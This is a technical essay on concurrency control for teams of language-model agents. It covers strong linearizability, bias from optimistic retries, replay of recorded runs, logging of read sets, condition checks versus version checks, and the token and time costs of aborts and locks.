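If the coin gave 0, bit 0 is now set and the reader returns 0. If it gave 2, bit 0 is clear and the reader returns 1. The average has dropped from 1 to ½.

The read overlapped the writes, so it could legally return either 1, which places it before them, or 0, which places it after them. The coin flip therefore determined whether the read came before or after a write that had already finished. The scheduler didn't need the result of the flip, since it follows the same three steps either way.

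### A serial order that can only grow

*Strong linearizability*, which Golab and colleagues proposed as a repair, rules out such late decisions. Every partial run must already have a serial order, and as the run continues, new operations may only join the end of it. Formally, some function *L* must assign a legal serial order to each run such that

if run α is a prefix of run β, then *L*(α) is a prefix of *L*(β).

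The three-bit register fails this condition. Consider the moment after the writer has written 2 and before it tosses the coin. *L* has three options for the unfinished read:

- *L* has placed the read before the write of 2. The read must then return 1, but it returns 0 if the coin gives 0.
- *L* has placed the read after the write of 2. The read must then return 2, which it never does under this schedule.
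- *L* has not placed the read yet. The read can then only come after the write of 2, so it can't return 1, but it does if the coin gives 2.

With strongly linearizable objects, a scheduler that sees each coin toss immediately has exactly the same power as with atomic objects. Golab and colleagues also proved that, in general, no weaker condition achieves this. They proved that no equally general condition exists for a more limited scheduler, one that can't intervene between a process's coin toss and its next shared operation.

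*Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, 2025) shows that strongly linearizable objects can be hard to build. For example, four or more processes can't build a strongly linearizable queue from simple reads, writes and swaps if some operation must always be able to finish. Programmers can meet both requirements for any object with *compare-and-swap*, an instruction that replaces a value only if it still equals an expected one. A store that runs each call under a single lock is also strongly linearizable, because the order in which calls take the lock fixes their serial order.

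### Properties of sets of runs

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) explains more generally that ordinary linearizability fails to preserve *hyperproperties*, which are statements about a whole set of runs. For example, "at most 1 percent of runs refund the wrong customer" is a hyperproperty because no single run can violate it, whereas you can check "payouts never exceed 100" one run at a time.

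Some secrecy requirements are also hyperproperties. In an example from Attiya and Enea, two threads each add a number to a shared stack and remove one, while a third thread holds a secret bit. With an atomic stack, no scheduler can make either removed number always equal the secret. With one published linearizable stack, a scheduler can pause both removals halfway, read the secret, and finish them in whichever order makes the first thread's number match it. The set of runs then reveals the secret, even though every value in each run is correct.

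Attiya and Enea define a stricter relation between an object and its specification that preserves hyperproperties, and show that this relation is equivalent to a *forward simulation*. In a forward simulation, each step of the real object corresponds to zero or more steps of the specification, chosen without knowledge of later steps. Strong linearizability is the special case in which the specification is atomic.

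### Replicated stores

This problem is most likely to affect agents that use a replicated store, which keeps copies of the data on several servers. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications* (Lahav and Shoham, 2024) analyzes a well-known register of this kind, called ABD. A write finishes once a majority of servers has stored it, and a read takes the newest value in the replies from some majority.

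Suppose a writer writes 1, writes 2 and then tosses a coin that gives 1 or 2. A reader reads once. With an atomic register, the read matches the coin with probability ½ under any schedule. With ABD and three servers, X, Y and Z, a scheduler can force a match every time:

1. The writer stores 1 on X and Y. Both then reply "1" to the reader, but the network delays their replies.
2. The writer stores 2 on Y and Z. Z replies "2" to the reader, and the network delays that reply too.
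3. The writer tosses the coin.
4. If the coin gives 1, the network delivers the replies from X and Y, and the reader returns 1. If it gives 2, the network delivers the replies from X and Z, and the reader returns 2.

Attiya and colleagues give a small program that stops with probability at least 1/2 when its registers are atomic. With ABD registers, a scheduler can keep it running forever. No strongly linearizable register can replace ABD in this setting, so Attiya and colleagues reduce the scheduler's power instead. Each operation repeats its query to the servers and then picks one of the results at random, so the result the scheduler manipulated may not be used. With two queries per operation, the program stops with probability at least 1/8, and more repetitions bring the probability closer to its value with atomic registers.

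Ordinary synchronization sometimes solves the problem. If the reader and the writer both wait at a barrier until the writes have finished, and only then toss the coin and read, the probability returns to ½ with ABD and the three other registers that Lahav and Shoham compare. They also show that this does not work for some other linearizable registers.

### Whether this affects agent teams

None of these theorems was written for language models, so applying them to agent teams is an inference. A model's sampling takes the place of the coin toss, and the network, the database and the other agents' speeds together act as the scheduler.

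Timing can depend on a model's output without anyone intending it, although the schedules above look contrived and a real network doesn't choose replies to match that output. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) studies schedulers that fix all their choices in advance and can't see random draws. Such a scheduler is usually much weaker than one that can. Suppose a cache holds one of two pages and, after each miss, picks at random which page to hold next. A scheduler that sees the draws can force a miss on every one of *n* requests, while one that can't see them does so with probability only 1/2ⁿ.

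Choices taken from a fixed list can still depend on a random draw if different outcomes use up different numbers of entries. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a program tosses a coin *x*. If *x* = 0, it takes one entry from the list for *y*, and in either case it then takes an entry for *z*. With the list "1, 0", *z* receives 1 when *x* = 1. When *x* = 0, *y* receives the 1 and *z* receives the 0. So *z* always equals *x*, even though the list was fixed without reference to the coin.

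Agents can produce the same effect when one decision needs more text or more tool calls than another, as in the audit. The effect should matter most when output affects timing, the team relies on a claim about frequencies, and the order of overlapping operations affects the result. Order can affect the result with any shared store, but some replicated stores make the problem worse by leaving the order undecided for longer. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in agent teams. An attacker who can see outputs and delay messages could make it much larger.

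Fixing the order before any agent runs prevents the order from depending on the agents' output. Lyu and colleagues' launch order does this if agents repair their work correctly. Another option, which Khan suggests, is a database such as Calvin that puts transactions in a global order before executing them. Strong linearizability wouldn't have helped the auditor, because the account was already atomic.

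### Retries that favor careless plans

Optimistic concurrency control can change the odds of which plan takes effect, even without an unusual schedule. It discards an agent's work if the data the agent read has since changed, and the agent tries again. Plans that rely on less data are more likely to pass this check.

Suppose 10 percent of an agent's plans are careless and 90 percent are careful. A careless plan survives validation 90 percent of the time and a careful one 50 percent. If every retry is independent, then of each 100 attempts:

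| | Attempts | Committed | Share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless plans | 10 | 9 | 16.7% |
| Careful plans | 90 | 45 | 83.3% |

Careless plans now make up one in six of the results, up from one in ten, even though the agent is no more careless than before. Each retry gives the agent another chance to produce a plan that passes because it checked less. Limiting retries leaves some tasks unfinished but doesn't change these shares.

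These survival rates are invented, but a plausible mechanism could produce similar ones. If each value has an independent 10 percent chance of changing before commit, a plan that relies on one value survives 90 percent of the time, and one that relies on seven survives 48 percent. In a busier system, where the chance is 30 percent, the rates fall to 70 and 8 percent, and careless plans would make up nearly half of all commits.

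Every commit in this example is valid, and the history can be serializable, so a proof that covers each run separately can't detect the bias. Khan's experiments count stale reads and aborted work but don't compare the quality of surviving and aborted plans, so the size of the bias in practice is unknown. Real retries also aren't independent, since an agent usually sees that its last attempt failed. It might respond by reading less to finish sooner, or by planning more carefully.

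The arithmetic is the same as for any imperfect filter. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a generator whose answers are correct with probability *r*, and a verifier that accepts correct answers with probability *c* and rejects wrong ones with probability *s*. The verifier then rejects a sample with probability

(1 − *c*)*r* + *s*(1 − *r*).

Retrying raises the share of correct answers only if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, that is, if *c* > 1 − *s*. If careful plans count as correct, the commit check above accepts 50% of correct plans (*c* = 0.5) and 90% of wrong ones (1 − *s* = 0.9), so retrying lowers the share of correct plans. The check tests whether a plan's data is fresh, which is only loosely related to whether the plan is good.

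The result also depends on how much the agent redoes after a failure. Suppose it picks supplier X or Y with equal probability and then drafts an order. Drafts for X pass validation 90 percent of the time, and drafts for Y 10 percent. If each failure restarts the whole task, X receives 90 percent of the committed orders. If the agent keeps its supplier and redoes only the draft until it passes, X receives half. Similarly, *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) warns that rejecting and redrawing single tokens during text generation can shift the probabilities among outputs that all satisfy the constraints.

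A designer could therefore have the agent keep its general approach after a failed commit and refresh only the data. In the first example, careless plans would still make up 10 percent of commits, provided every task eventually finishes. Two-phase locking needs no commit check, although the system may still roll back some agents to break deadlocks.

### What a recording can reproduce

Since the same prompt can produce different outputs, engineers often record the outputs of a run and play them back. *Durable execution* engines such as Temporal use this technique to recover from crashes. The engine logs the result of each completed step. After a crash, it reruns the workflow code from the beginning, using the logged results instead of repeating completed steps, until it reaches the point where the run stopped. An agent's workflow can then continue without its operator paying for the same model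 calls twice.

Khan cites these engines as a production setting where the determinism assumption holds. It holds during replay, because the log makes past steps repeatable, but the model still samples when it first runs a step, so new calls remain unpredictable.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) states conditions under which replay must reproduce the original result. The interpreter that runs the steps must be deterministic, the record must include every input, and changes to the same resource must happen in the recorded order. The proof goes step by step, showing that a deterministic interpreter given the same state and the same next input reaches the same next state. The guarantee does not cover dependencies that are random and unrecorded.

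Rerunning the agents without a recording is much less reliable. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks and tried to reproduce each failure three times. Even with the model's temperature set to zero, which should make it always choose the most likely token, full reruns reproduced the original failure in only 68.0 percent of attempts. Replaying the recorded steps up to the failure and then continuing live raised this to 80.8 percent. An AI judge decided which failures counted as the same, and a check of 72 of its decisions found five errors, all reproductions it had missed.

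Successful runs were even less stable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. If an engineer adds a lock and one rerun succeeds, that is therefore little evidence that the lock helped.

### Why a new schedule voids the recording

A recording covers only the order of events that produced it. In the refund run, both agents read 100, and the recording contains B's decision to pay 50. To test the lock, an engineer needs B to read after A has written 30. B's context then contains 30 instead of 100, and the recording has no model output for that context. Replaying the old decision would make B pay 50 from a balance of 30, which the real agent might never do.

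Replay tools handle this mismatch differently:

- *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each recorded response by a hash of the entire request, so a changed balance in the prompt finds no match.
- Luan and colleagues' system compares each request with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. It uses the recorded order only for checking and leaves the framework's own scheduler in control, so it can't force a different order.
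- Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replay some steps from the record and run others live with new code. Their tool numbers the calls to each named step and checks only that the counts match.

The last design could hide a concurrency fault. If two agents use the same step name and run in the opposite order, the tool would give each agent the other's recorded answer, and the counts would still match. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their check misses reorderings that keep the counts unchanged, and that their tool doesn't capture parallel tool calls. They built the tool to test fixes such as a cap on refunds, and it handled all six of their recorded incidents correctly.

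An engineer who wants to test a new order therefore has to run the model live from the first changed read onwards. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) similarly argues that recorded tool replies are not enough if the agent makes a different call, so the test needs a rule for calls that match nothing in the recording. It also warns that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee that a model will produce the same output again.

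### Testing many schedules

For ordinary programs, testers can control the scheduler and try many interleavings. *REINS* (2026) describes two approaches. Systematic testing enumerates the interleavings up to some limit, such as a maximum number of times that one thread interrupts another. Random testing samples them, and one method, PCT, guarantees a minimum chance of finding a bug. For a program with *n* threads and *k* steps, PCT triggers a bug that depends on *d* ordering constraints with probability at least

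1 / (*n* · *k*^(*d*−1)).

The refund shop has two agents and four steps, and the overpayment requires two ordering constraints (each agent reads before the other writes). If both agents always ask for large refunds, PCT therefore finds the overpayment with a probability of at least 1/8 per test.

If both agents ask for large refunds in only 1 percent of runs, and the schedule doesn't depend on what they ask for, the guarantee drops to 1 in 800. Each test also needs live model calls. Testing with real agents is therefore a slow way to find faults that need both a rare schedule and a rare output.

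A tester can replace the language model with a stub that returns each permitted action in turn. If two agents each choose among three amounts, six interleavings and nine pairs of amounts give at most 54 cases, which a computer can check almost instantly. This is model checking applied to the real tools instead of a formal description of them. It can find possible failures, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur.

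### Estimating how often failures occur

Probabilistic model checking can answer the second question if someone supplies the probabilities. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* explains that this method extends model checking to Markov chains, in which every step has a known probability, and to Markov decision processes, in which some choices remain open. For an agent team, the model's outputs can have probabilities while the order in which agents act remains open. The checker then calculates the highest and lowest probability of failure over all possible schedules.

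Suppose that in the original shop, with separate reads and writes, A refunds 70 or 30 and B refunds 50 or 20, each with probability ½. Only 70 plus 50 exceeds 100, so the probability of overpaying is ¼ under the worst schedule and zero under the best. With the conditional debit, it is zero under every schedule, regardless of how often the agents choose each amount.

Reliable probabilities are hard to get. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) queries a model for its action in every state it can reach, builds a Markov chain from the answers, and passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The results are exact, but only for a model that acts on the current state alone and always gives the same answer in that state. The paper fixes seeds to make the answers repeatable. Agents in a team act on a growing context, so two agents facing the same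 database may behave differently if they have read different things. Including the whole context in the state would create too many states to check.

Other papers have applied the idea more narrowly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks probabilities within a model's text generation. *ProbGuard* (2025) treats an agent and its environment as a system that moves randomly between states, to predict unsafe behavior while the agent runs. Such probability estimates depend on the model, prompts and workload, so they need updating whenever any of these changes.

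Probabilities can also help to show that a loop ends. A nondeterministic model of a reviewer includes the run in which the reviewer rejects every draft. If the reviewer approves each draft with probability at least 10 percent, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the loop ends with probability 1, after at most ten rounds on average.

The words "whatever has happened before" are hard to justify for a language model that can see its own earlier rejections. If its chance of approving a draft starts at ½ and halves with each new draft, then in about 29 percent of runs it never approves one. A limit on the number of rounds, written in ordinary code, always ends the loop, as long as each model call returns.

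## What the system can see of an agent's reads, and which stale reads matter

Most safety proofs still hold when an agent's output is random, but proofs for commit-time checks also require the runtime to have recorded everything the agent read. This is easy for a bank's transfer program, because every read is a database query. An agent, however, can rely on anything in its context, such as a value it fetched an hour ago or a figure from another agent's message. The runtime can't check whether an unrecorded value still holds.

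### A log of what each agent fetched

Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, describes a server that works out the read set without asking the agent. The server stores shared state as items, each with a name, a version number and some text. Agents fetch items with ordinary web requests that carry the agent's identity. Before the server returns an item, it adds the item's name and version to that agent's log. When the agent submits a write, the server then does the following:

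1. It takes a lock that blocks all other commits.
2. It compares every other item in the agent's log with the current version, and rejects the write if any has changed.
3. It rejects the write if the item being written has changed since the version the agent expected.
4. It stores the new text, raises the version number and releases the lock.

Web servers have long offered the third step. Khan's addition is the second, which covers items that the agent read but doesn't write.

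In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django. One writes a database migration and another writes tests, and both have read version 3 of a schema description, which specifies PostgreSQL. A third agent then switches the schema to SQLite, which creates version 4. S-Bus rejects the first two agents' writes because they relied on version 3, and the agents read version 4 and redo their work. Without this check, they would commit work for the wrong database, and no error would appear because each writes only to its own item.

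The resulting guarantee, which Khan calls *Observable-Read Isolation*, is that no item in the agent's log changes between the logged fetch and the commit. Khan used the TLA+ proof system to prove this for any number of agents, but the proof covers only the algorithm, not the server's code.

Khan also had four agents design the parts of a data pipeline together. With the check turned off, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated version of another agent's part, and with it on, none of 638 did. The rate without the check was high because the test was designed so that every agent kept reading parts that the others kept rewriting. Khan didn't measure whether those 590 commits made the designs worse.

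### How much of the read set the log covers

The guarantee depends on what the log covers, so Khan measured how many of the agents' references to shared items it captures. Over 8,400 steps of programming work, only 26.1 percent of references matched a fetch in the same step, ranging from 16 to 49 percent across ten kinds of task. In the other cases, the agent used an item it had not fetched in that step.

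This figure makes the log look worse than it is, because an item fetched at step 5 is still in the log at step 12. In a second measurement, covering the whole session, the log contained 99.8 percent of the items that agents reported using. Agents had fetched 44.3 percent in the same step and 55.5 percent earlier. (Khan elsewhere describes the first measurement as counting only items that the agent had never fetched in the session. That is hard to reconcile with the second result, so the same-step description is probably the right one.)

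The 99.8 percent figure depends on agents' own reports of what they had used, and agents often overreported. Khan had two language models and a person judge 400 cases from a different, single-agent workload. The models judged 32 percent of the claimed uses to be unsupported, and the person judged 49 percent to be unsupported. Both rates are rough, since the main model judge and the person both gave a clear yes or no in only 93 of the cases.

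Khan's conclusion that the log covers less than 70 percent of genuine reads doesn't follow. Suppose agents report 1,000 uses and the log contains 998 of them. If 320 of the reports are false, 680 are genuine, and the log lacks at most two of those. It therefore covers at least 99.7 percent of the genuine uses that agents reported. Multiplying 99.8 percent by 68 percent gives the share of all reports that are both logged and genuine, not the share of genuine uses that are logged.

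The larger uncertainty is about influences that agents don't report. The log also doesn't record values that reached the agent by another route, such as a second store with its own log.

Khan tried to recover missing reads from the agents' text. A keyword search found 7 percent of the uses that agents reported, and separate language models that analyzed the text found 59 to 77 percent. Even perfect detection would not be enough, because the log must hold the version the model actually read. In another test, a program looked for references missing from the log and fetched those items on the agent's behalf. The log then held the current version and the check passed, but the model had already written its text from the old value. All 20 trials ended with corrupted results, as they did with no protection.

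### Declared, traced and mediated reads

A server log is one of several ways to obtain a read set.

| Method | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log fetches at the server | S-Bus | values that arrive by another route |
| Have each tool declare what it reads | CoAgent | anything the declaration omits |
| Have the agent declare what it used | optional mode of S-Bus | influences the agent doesn't report |
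| Trace the tool while it runs | TomasuLLM | the model's own use of its context |
| Pass every input through trusted software | He and Yu | nothing, if no other route exists |

Having agents declare which items they used should reduce needless rejections, because the server can ignore items that an agent fetched but never used. Khan says this mode produces no false rejections. That seems too optimistic for agents that did not use a third to a half of the items they declare, since a change to any of those unused items can block the commit.

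Tools also have trouble declaring their reads, because a shell command such as "run the tests" may open hundreds of files without naming any of them. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces the files that each command opens. It saves time by predicting a coding agent's next commands and running them early in a private copy of the project. When the agent requests a command, the system uses the early result only if every file the command read still has the same version. If it can't trace a command reliably, it runs that command in the normal order. In 4,010 audited checks, it never accepted a result it should have rejected.

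Tracing shows what a command read, but not which parts of the context the model used to write the next command. Yu and colleagues account for this limit in their system, which never runs a predicted edit early because the content of an edit depends on what the agent has read.

He and Yu avoid this limit with the sealed record described earlier, which covers everything the model receives, including the agent's stored memories. Because the record also includes inputs the model never used, it leads to more rejections. If each value has an independent 1 percent chance of changing before commit, an agent checked on five values fails about 5 percent of the time, and one checked on a hundred fails about 63 percent.

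### Whether a stale value changes the decision

Many of those rejections would be unnecessary if the agent would have done the same thing with the current value. In the later work on verified detection, Khan tested this by prompting agents again with the same context, but with the current value in place of the stale one, and comparing the two decisions.

In a controlled test, the agent had to assign one of three priorities to a ticket. Khan also took flagged reads from earlier sessions in which agents edited and reviewed a document or handled a support ticket.

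| Agent's task | Decisions that changed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a priority (controlled) | 150 of 200 | 75% | 68–81% |
| Review a shared document | 43 of 43 | 100% | 92–100% |
| Resolve a ticket | 18 of 33 | 54.5% | 36–72% |
| Write a definition as editor | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0–4% |

The reviewer's whole task was to assess the document, so a stale copy always produced the wrong review. The engineer who resolved tickets needed the priority but could often work from the ticket. The editor wrote its definition without relying on what it had read. In the sessions with an editor and a reviewer, the detector flagged 143 reads, but only the reviewer's 43 (30 percent) affected a decision.

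In every flagged read from real sessions, the agent had read an item before anyone had written to it. The last three rows therefore compare an empty value with a real one, which is a bigger difference than most updates make. Only the controlled test compared an old value with a new one, and its 75 percent depends on which pairs of values Khan chose, because a change that crossed a boundary between priorities almost always altered the decision and a smaller change did not.

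A language model judged whether the free-text answers differed in substance. A person who checked 60 of its verdicts agreed with 59, so the judging seems sound. Some of the engineer's changes may still be ordinary variation between samples. Khan could have measured that variation by prompting again with the old value.

Khan suggests adding to each flag an estimate of how often stale reads matter for that agent's role, so that a runtime could abort only when the estimate is high. This would save editors like the one in the test a lot of wasted work. But a role average is only a rough guide to a single case. An editor who copies a price from a document depends completely on that price, and in the controlled test the outcome depended on which boundary the value crossed, not on the role. CoAgent instead asks the agent to judge each change. A third option is to write the boundary down and have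 a program check whether the value has crossed it.

### Version checks and condition checks

Zheng and colleagues compared such a check with version checks on sixteen operations, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting a role. They applied both kinds of check to the same proposals, using the pairs of dangerous and harmless changes described earlier. A separate program examined what a PostgreSQL database had stored.

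One operation promotes a data snapshot to official use. The agent has read version 17 of the snapshot's record, which shows that the snapshot passed validation and that policy allows its promotion. The table shows how three checks respond to a change made before the agent commits.

| Change before commit | Any write in the database blocks | New version of the record blocks | Failed condition blocks |
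|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails; version 18 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Audit field updated; version 18 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| Note added elsewhere; still version 17 | blocked | allowed | allowed |

In the second row, the version has changed but the snapshot is still eligible. The version check can't distinguish this from the first row because it compares only the version numbers, which are 17 and 18 in both cases. The condition check reads the validation result and the other required fields at the moment of the write.

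After harmless changes, the check for any write blocked all writes, the version check blocked 80 percent, and the condition check blocked none. In a more natural test, sixteen other programs wrote at random times while agents paused for 0.3 seconds. The version check needlessly blocked 4.8 percent of attempts when 10 percent of the other writes were harmless, and 45.5 percent when 70 percent were harmless. The advantage of a condition check over a version check therefore depends on the share of changes around an agent that are harmless.

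### What an incomplete condition lets through

The condition check performs well only if its conditions are complete. Zheng and colleagues removed them one at a time and replayed the proposals from their three main models.

| Condition removed | Unsafe writes, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|
| Policy allows the action | 8.0% |
| The item is in the required state | 6.4% |
| Nobody has already applied the effect | 4.0% |
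| The item's data are intact | 0.0% |

These shares look small because most decisions didn't involve the danger that the missing condition guards against. In the scripted tests, removing the policy condition let through every operation whose permission had just changed, and removing the required-state condition let through 81 percent of operations based on a stale read.

Removing the condition on intact data did no harm because the check for repeated effects caught the same cases, but the unsafe writes returned when both were removed. A wrong condition was as bad as a missing one, and a check that read policy from an outdated cache again let through every revoked permission.

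One of the five unforeseen hazards described earlier was a new reference to a file that an agent was about to delete. Zheng and colleagues tried to fix this by allowing the deletion only if no references to the file existed. This worked if the reference was already in the database when the deletion started. If another program was still adding the reference, the file was still deleted in all 100 trials, because the check used data from before the reference was committed. The unsafe deletions stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock before checking. A condition that spans several tables therefore needs its own concurrency control.

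*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* describes a more selective way to run condition checks. Lyu and colleagues' system records which inputs and conditions each pending action depends on, and when an input changes, it rechecks only the conditions the change could affect. Designers can also write rules for changes they know are harmless, such as a customer's new display name, and the system then just updates that detail. If it is unclear which inputs a decision relied on, the system can link the decision to every input the agent received. If one of these inputs changes and no precise check covers it, the system makes the agent plan again or blocks the action. This guards against missing links between inputs and decisions, but Lyu and colleagues say it can't make up for a condition nobody wrote down.

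In their tests, a system that rejected every version change forced a new plan after each of the 84,000 harmless changes, while their own system never did. But the tests repeated fifteen cases, used no language model, and took both the conditions and the correct answers from the same rules. They therefore show that the program follows its rules, but don't test whether designers will write good rules.

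### When every commit is valid but the text contradicts itself

Version checks establish what Khan calls structural correctness, which concerns the order of reads and writes and can be decided from a log alone. Semantic correctness concerns what the stored content means, such as whether a plan makes sense as a whole.

Khan had four agents write to one shared text for tasks such as rebalancing a portfolio or updating a patient's record. In half of the 180 runs, S-Bus rejected outdated writes and the agents retried, so that no agent's contribution would be lost. In the other half, each write replaced the one before.

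| | S-Bus | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions kept | 53% | 25% |
| Final texts judged contradictory | 90 of 90 (100%) | 77 of 90 (85.6%) |
| Final texts judged consistent | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |

As designed, S-Bus kept about twice as many contributions as overwriting, but they disagreed with one another. In the portfolio task, one agent might set the share of equities to 65 percent and the next to 60 percent, and the final text contained both figures. Overwriting removed some contradictions by removing the work that caused them, but 85.6 percent of its texts were still contradictory, compared with 100 percent for S-Bus. That gap matters less than the high failure rates of both methods, because the judge was GPT-4o-mini and nobody had checked its verdicts on coherence against a person's.

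Better concurrency control would not have helped. An agent can read the current text, see "65 percent" and add "60 percent" without removing the earlier figure. Its read is fresh, its commit is valid and the run matches a serial order. Eswaran and colleagues argue that serial runs keep data consistent, but they assume that each transaction leaves the data consistent when it runs alone. This agent's transaction breaks that assumption because it leaves both figures in the text.

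In another experiment with one shared text, fresher information was even associated with worse results. The judge found corrupted output in 40.6 percent of runs where every agent had the current text, and in 29.1 percent of runs where one agent worked from an old copy. Khan's explanation is that agents with the current text all proposed fixes for the same problem, while the agent with the old copy worked on something else.

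When each agent had its own item to write, the judge rated all 600 runs coherent, with or without the check. Khan concludes that S-Bus is harmless in that setting. The experiment also found no benefit to the quality of the work, but it couldn't have detected one because every run got full marks.

Khan recommends that agents take turns when they write to one text. Each agent can then read what the last one wrote, but the contradiction remains unless the agent also revises it. A check before each commit that the plan contains exactly one figure for equities would catch this contradiction, but somebody would have to write that rule, and another for every other point on which the agents might disagree.

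## What it costs to prevent conflicts

When a commit check rejects an agent's write, the agent also loses the reasoning behind it. A rejection matters little to an ordinary database program, which can run again in milliseconds. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*ATCC*, 2026) built an agent that books flights through a database. A booking took about 20 seconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for an ordinary transaction. After an abort, the agent often had to repeat 8 to 15 queries. In the worst case it wasted about 100,000 tokens, the small units of text for which model providers charge.

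Locks can avoid the repeated work, but they make other agents wait. If each agent in the refund shop locks the balance for a minute while its model runs, the shop can process at most 60 refunds an hour, however many agents it has. Lyu and colleagues add that agents read widely, for example by listing a whole cluster, so each agent must lock many objects.

### How much time there is to save

Conflict prevention can at best preserve the time saved by working in parallel, and that saving is often small. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without parallel sub-agents. Mean token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high with sub-agents. On four of the benchmarks, the parallel version took longer in eleven of twelve comparisons.

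Parallel work sometimes improved the result instead. On a benchmark that involves building repositories from a description, Codex solved 57.7 percent of tasks with sub-agents and 34.6 percent without. But a team can lose time even when its agents don't conflict over data. In one run, Kimi's main agent gave 20 sub-agents separate commands to write and then waited for all of them. The time limit expired before the main agent could test the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

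### Two measurements that seem to disagree

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on their ten pairs of conflicting tasks. All figures are relative to running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Speed | Tokens | Interruptions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | none |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | higher than serial | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts |
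| CoAgent (notify and repair) | 1.4× | 1.15× | no deadlocks or aborts |

Running two tasks at once less than doubles the speed, even without coordination, because the pair takes as long as its slower task. CoAgent therefore achieves most of the possible speedup, while locking achieves almost none and optimistic concurrency control is slower than running the tasks one after the other.

In the canary case, running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds. Under locking, both agents took shared locks on much of the cluster, and after about 16 seconds each needed to write something the other had locked. The system aborted B, which waited for A and then started again, so the pair took 53.1 seconds. Under optimistic control, B worked to the end, failed its check and discarded about 32 seconds of work, so the pair took 63.7 seconds. With CoAgent, B repaired one field and the pair took 32.8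 seconds.

Lyu and colleagues write that their optimistic method aborts an agent at the first conflict, which doesn't match this timeline. Even if B had restarted when A made its first repair, at about 16 seconds, the pair could have finished in about 48 seconds at best, which is almost no faster than taking turns.

Khan reports much lower overhead. Serializable snapshot isolation added about 8 percent to token use on the plan-execute workload and had no clear overhead on the others. Locking used about as many tokens as no protection on two workloads. On triage, it used 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o and about 2.2 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Khan gives 2.3 as the upper bound).

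The experiments differ in three ways that explain most of this gap.

- **Contention.** Lyu and colleagues built every pair of tasks to conflict. In plan-execute, the agents work in sequence and conflicts almost never arise, so for the 8 percent figure Khan made each commit fail with a probability of 5 percent.
- **Task length.** Khan's sessions with GPT-4o in the timing study lasted 5 to 9 seconds, so an abort had less work to destroy.
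- **What the agents redo.** In Lyu and colleagues' trials, an aborted agent repeated its whole task. In Khan's edit-review sessions, the snapshot runtime rejected the reviewer's commit every time, yet a session cost 0.311 cents with protection and 0.313 cents without. Redoing the review would have raised that cost noticeably, so the near-zero overhead is the price of discarding work without replacing it.

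Khan's agents also took turns in the main trial, so a lock could not delay another agent that was ready to work in parallel. Khan's results show that prevention can add little overhead when conflicts are rare, but they don't contradict the high overhead that Lyu and colleagues found when every task conflicts.

### What an abort adds to the bill

Khan also ran a test in which agents did redo aborted work. Between 2 and 16 agents using GPT-4o-mini competed for one item, or eight agents shared between 2 and 32 items. Across 155 paired sessions, the extra token cost of optimistic control fitted a straight line:

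overhead = 0.1% + 108% × abort rate.

Each abort therefore required about one more generation. The middle column below gives values from the line. The last column gives the average number of extra attempts per success, *a*/(1 − *a*), if the abort rate *a* is instead the share of all attempts that fail and every retry is as likely to fail as the first attempt.

| Abort rate | Overhead on Khan's line | Overhead if retries fail equally often |
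|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 14% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 100% |

The 5 percent row is extrapolated from the line, because the lowest rate Khan measured was 9 percent, with an overhead of 9.9 percent. A rate of 5 percent is still compatible with the 8 percent found on plan-execute, whose 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 14 percent.

Papers define "abort rate" differently, so anyone who uses Khan's line has to check the definition first. Lyu and colleagues report 0.95 aborts per trial, and each trial contains two tasks with many generations each. That is about 0.48 aborts per task, for which Khan's line gives an overhead of 51 percent. The measured overhead was 83 percent. One possible reason for the gap is that longer tasks are more likely to be out of date by the time they commit, so aborts fall mainly on the tasks that take the most work to redo. Zhou and colleagues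 use a different unit. Their formula gives about 27,000 tokens for a transaction of ten queries without aborts, and they estimate more than 500,000 tokens for optimistic control under heavy contention. Their "abort rate" must then be above 17, so it can only mean restarts per completed transaction.

Locking added almost no tokens in Khan's high-contention test, but waiting time grew several-fold with 16 agents. Khan calculated those times from single model calls instead of running the agents in parallel. On triage, locking used more tokens because agents waited and retried. A runtime can probably avoid much of that extra use by holding the tool call until the lock is free, so that the model doesn't have to process a refusal and repeat the call.

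### Switching from checks to locks during a task

Checks waste work when conflicts are common, and locks waste time when conflicts are rare, so a system can switch between them as the agent proceeds. Zhou and colleagues' system, ATCC, uses a pattern they found in the flight-booking agent, which explored widely, then narrowed its options, and finally booked. The booking phase contained over 90 percent of the writes but touched only 3 percent of the rows.

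ATCC starts every transaction without locks. It checks for signs that the agent is close to committing, such as several writes in a row or repeated reads of the same rows. It also checks for signs of contention, such as earlier retries. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then determines whether to lock some rows, usually the busiest ones. Before ATCC locks a row the agent has already read, it checks that the row hasn't changed. When two transactions need the same lock, the one with more accumulated work, waiting and retries has priority, and ATCC may abort the other. Writes stay in a buffer until commit, so short transactions can still read the last committed values.

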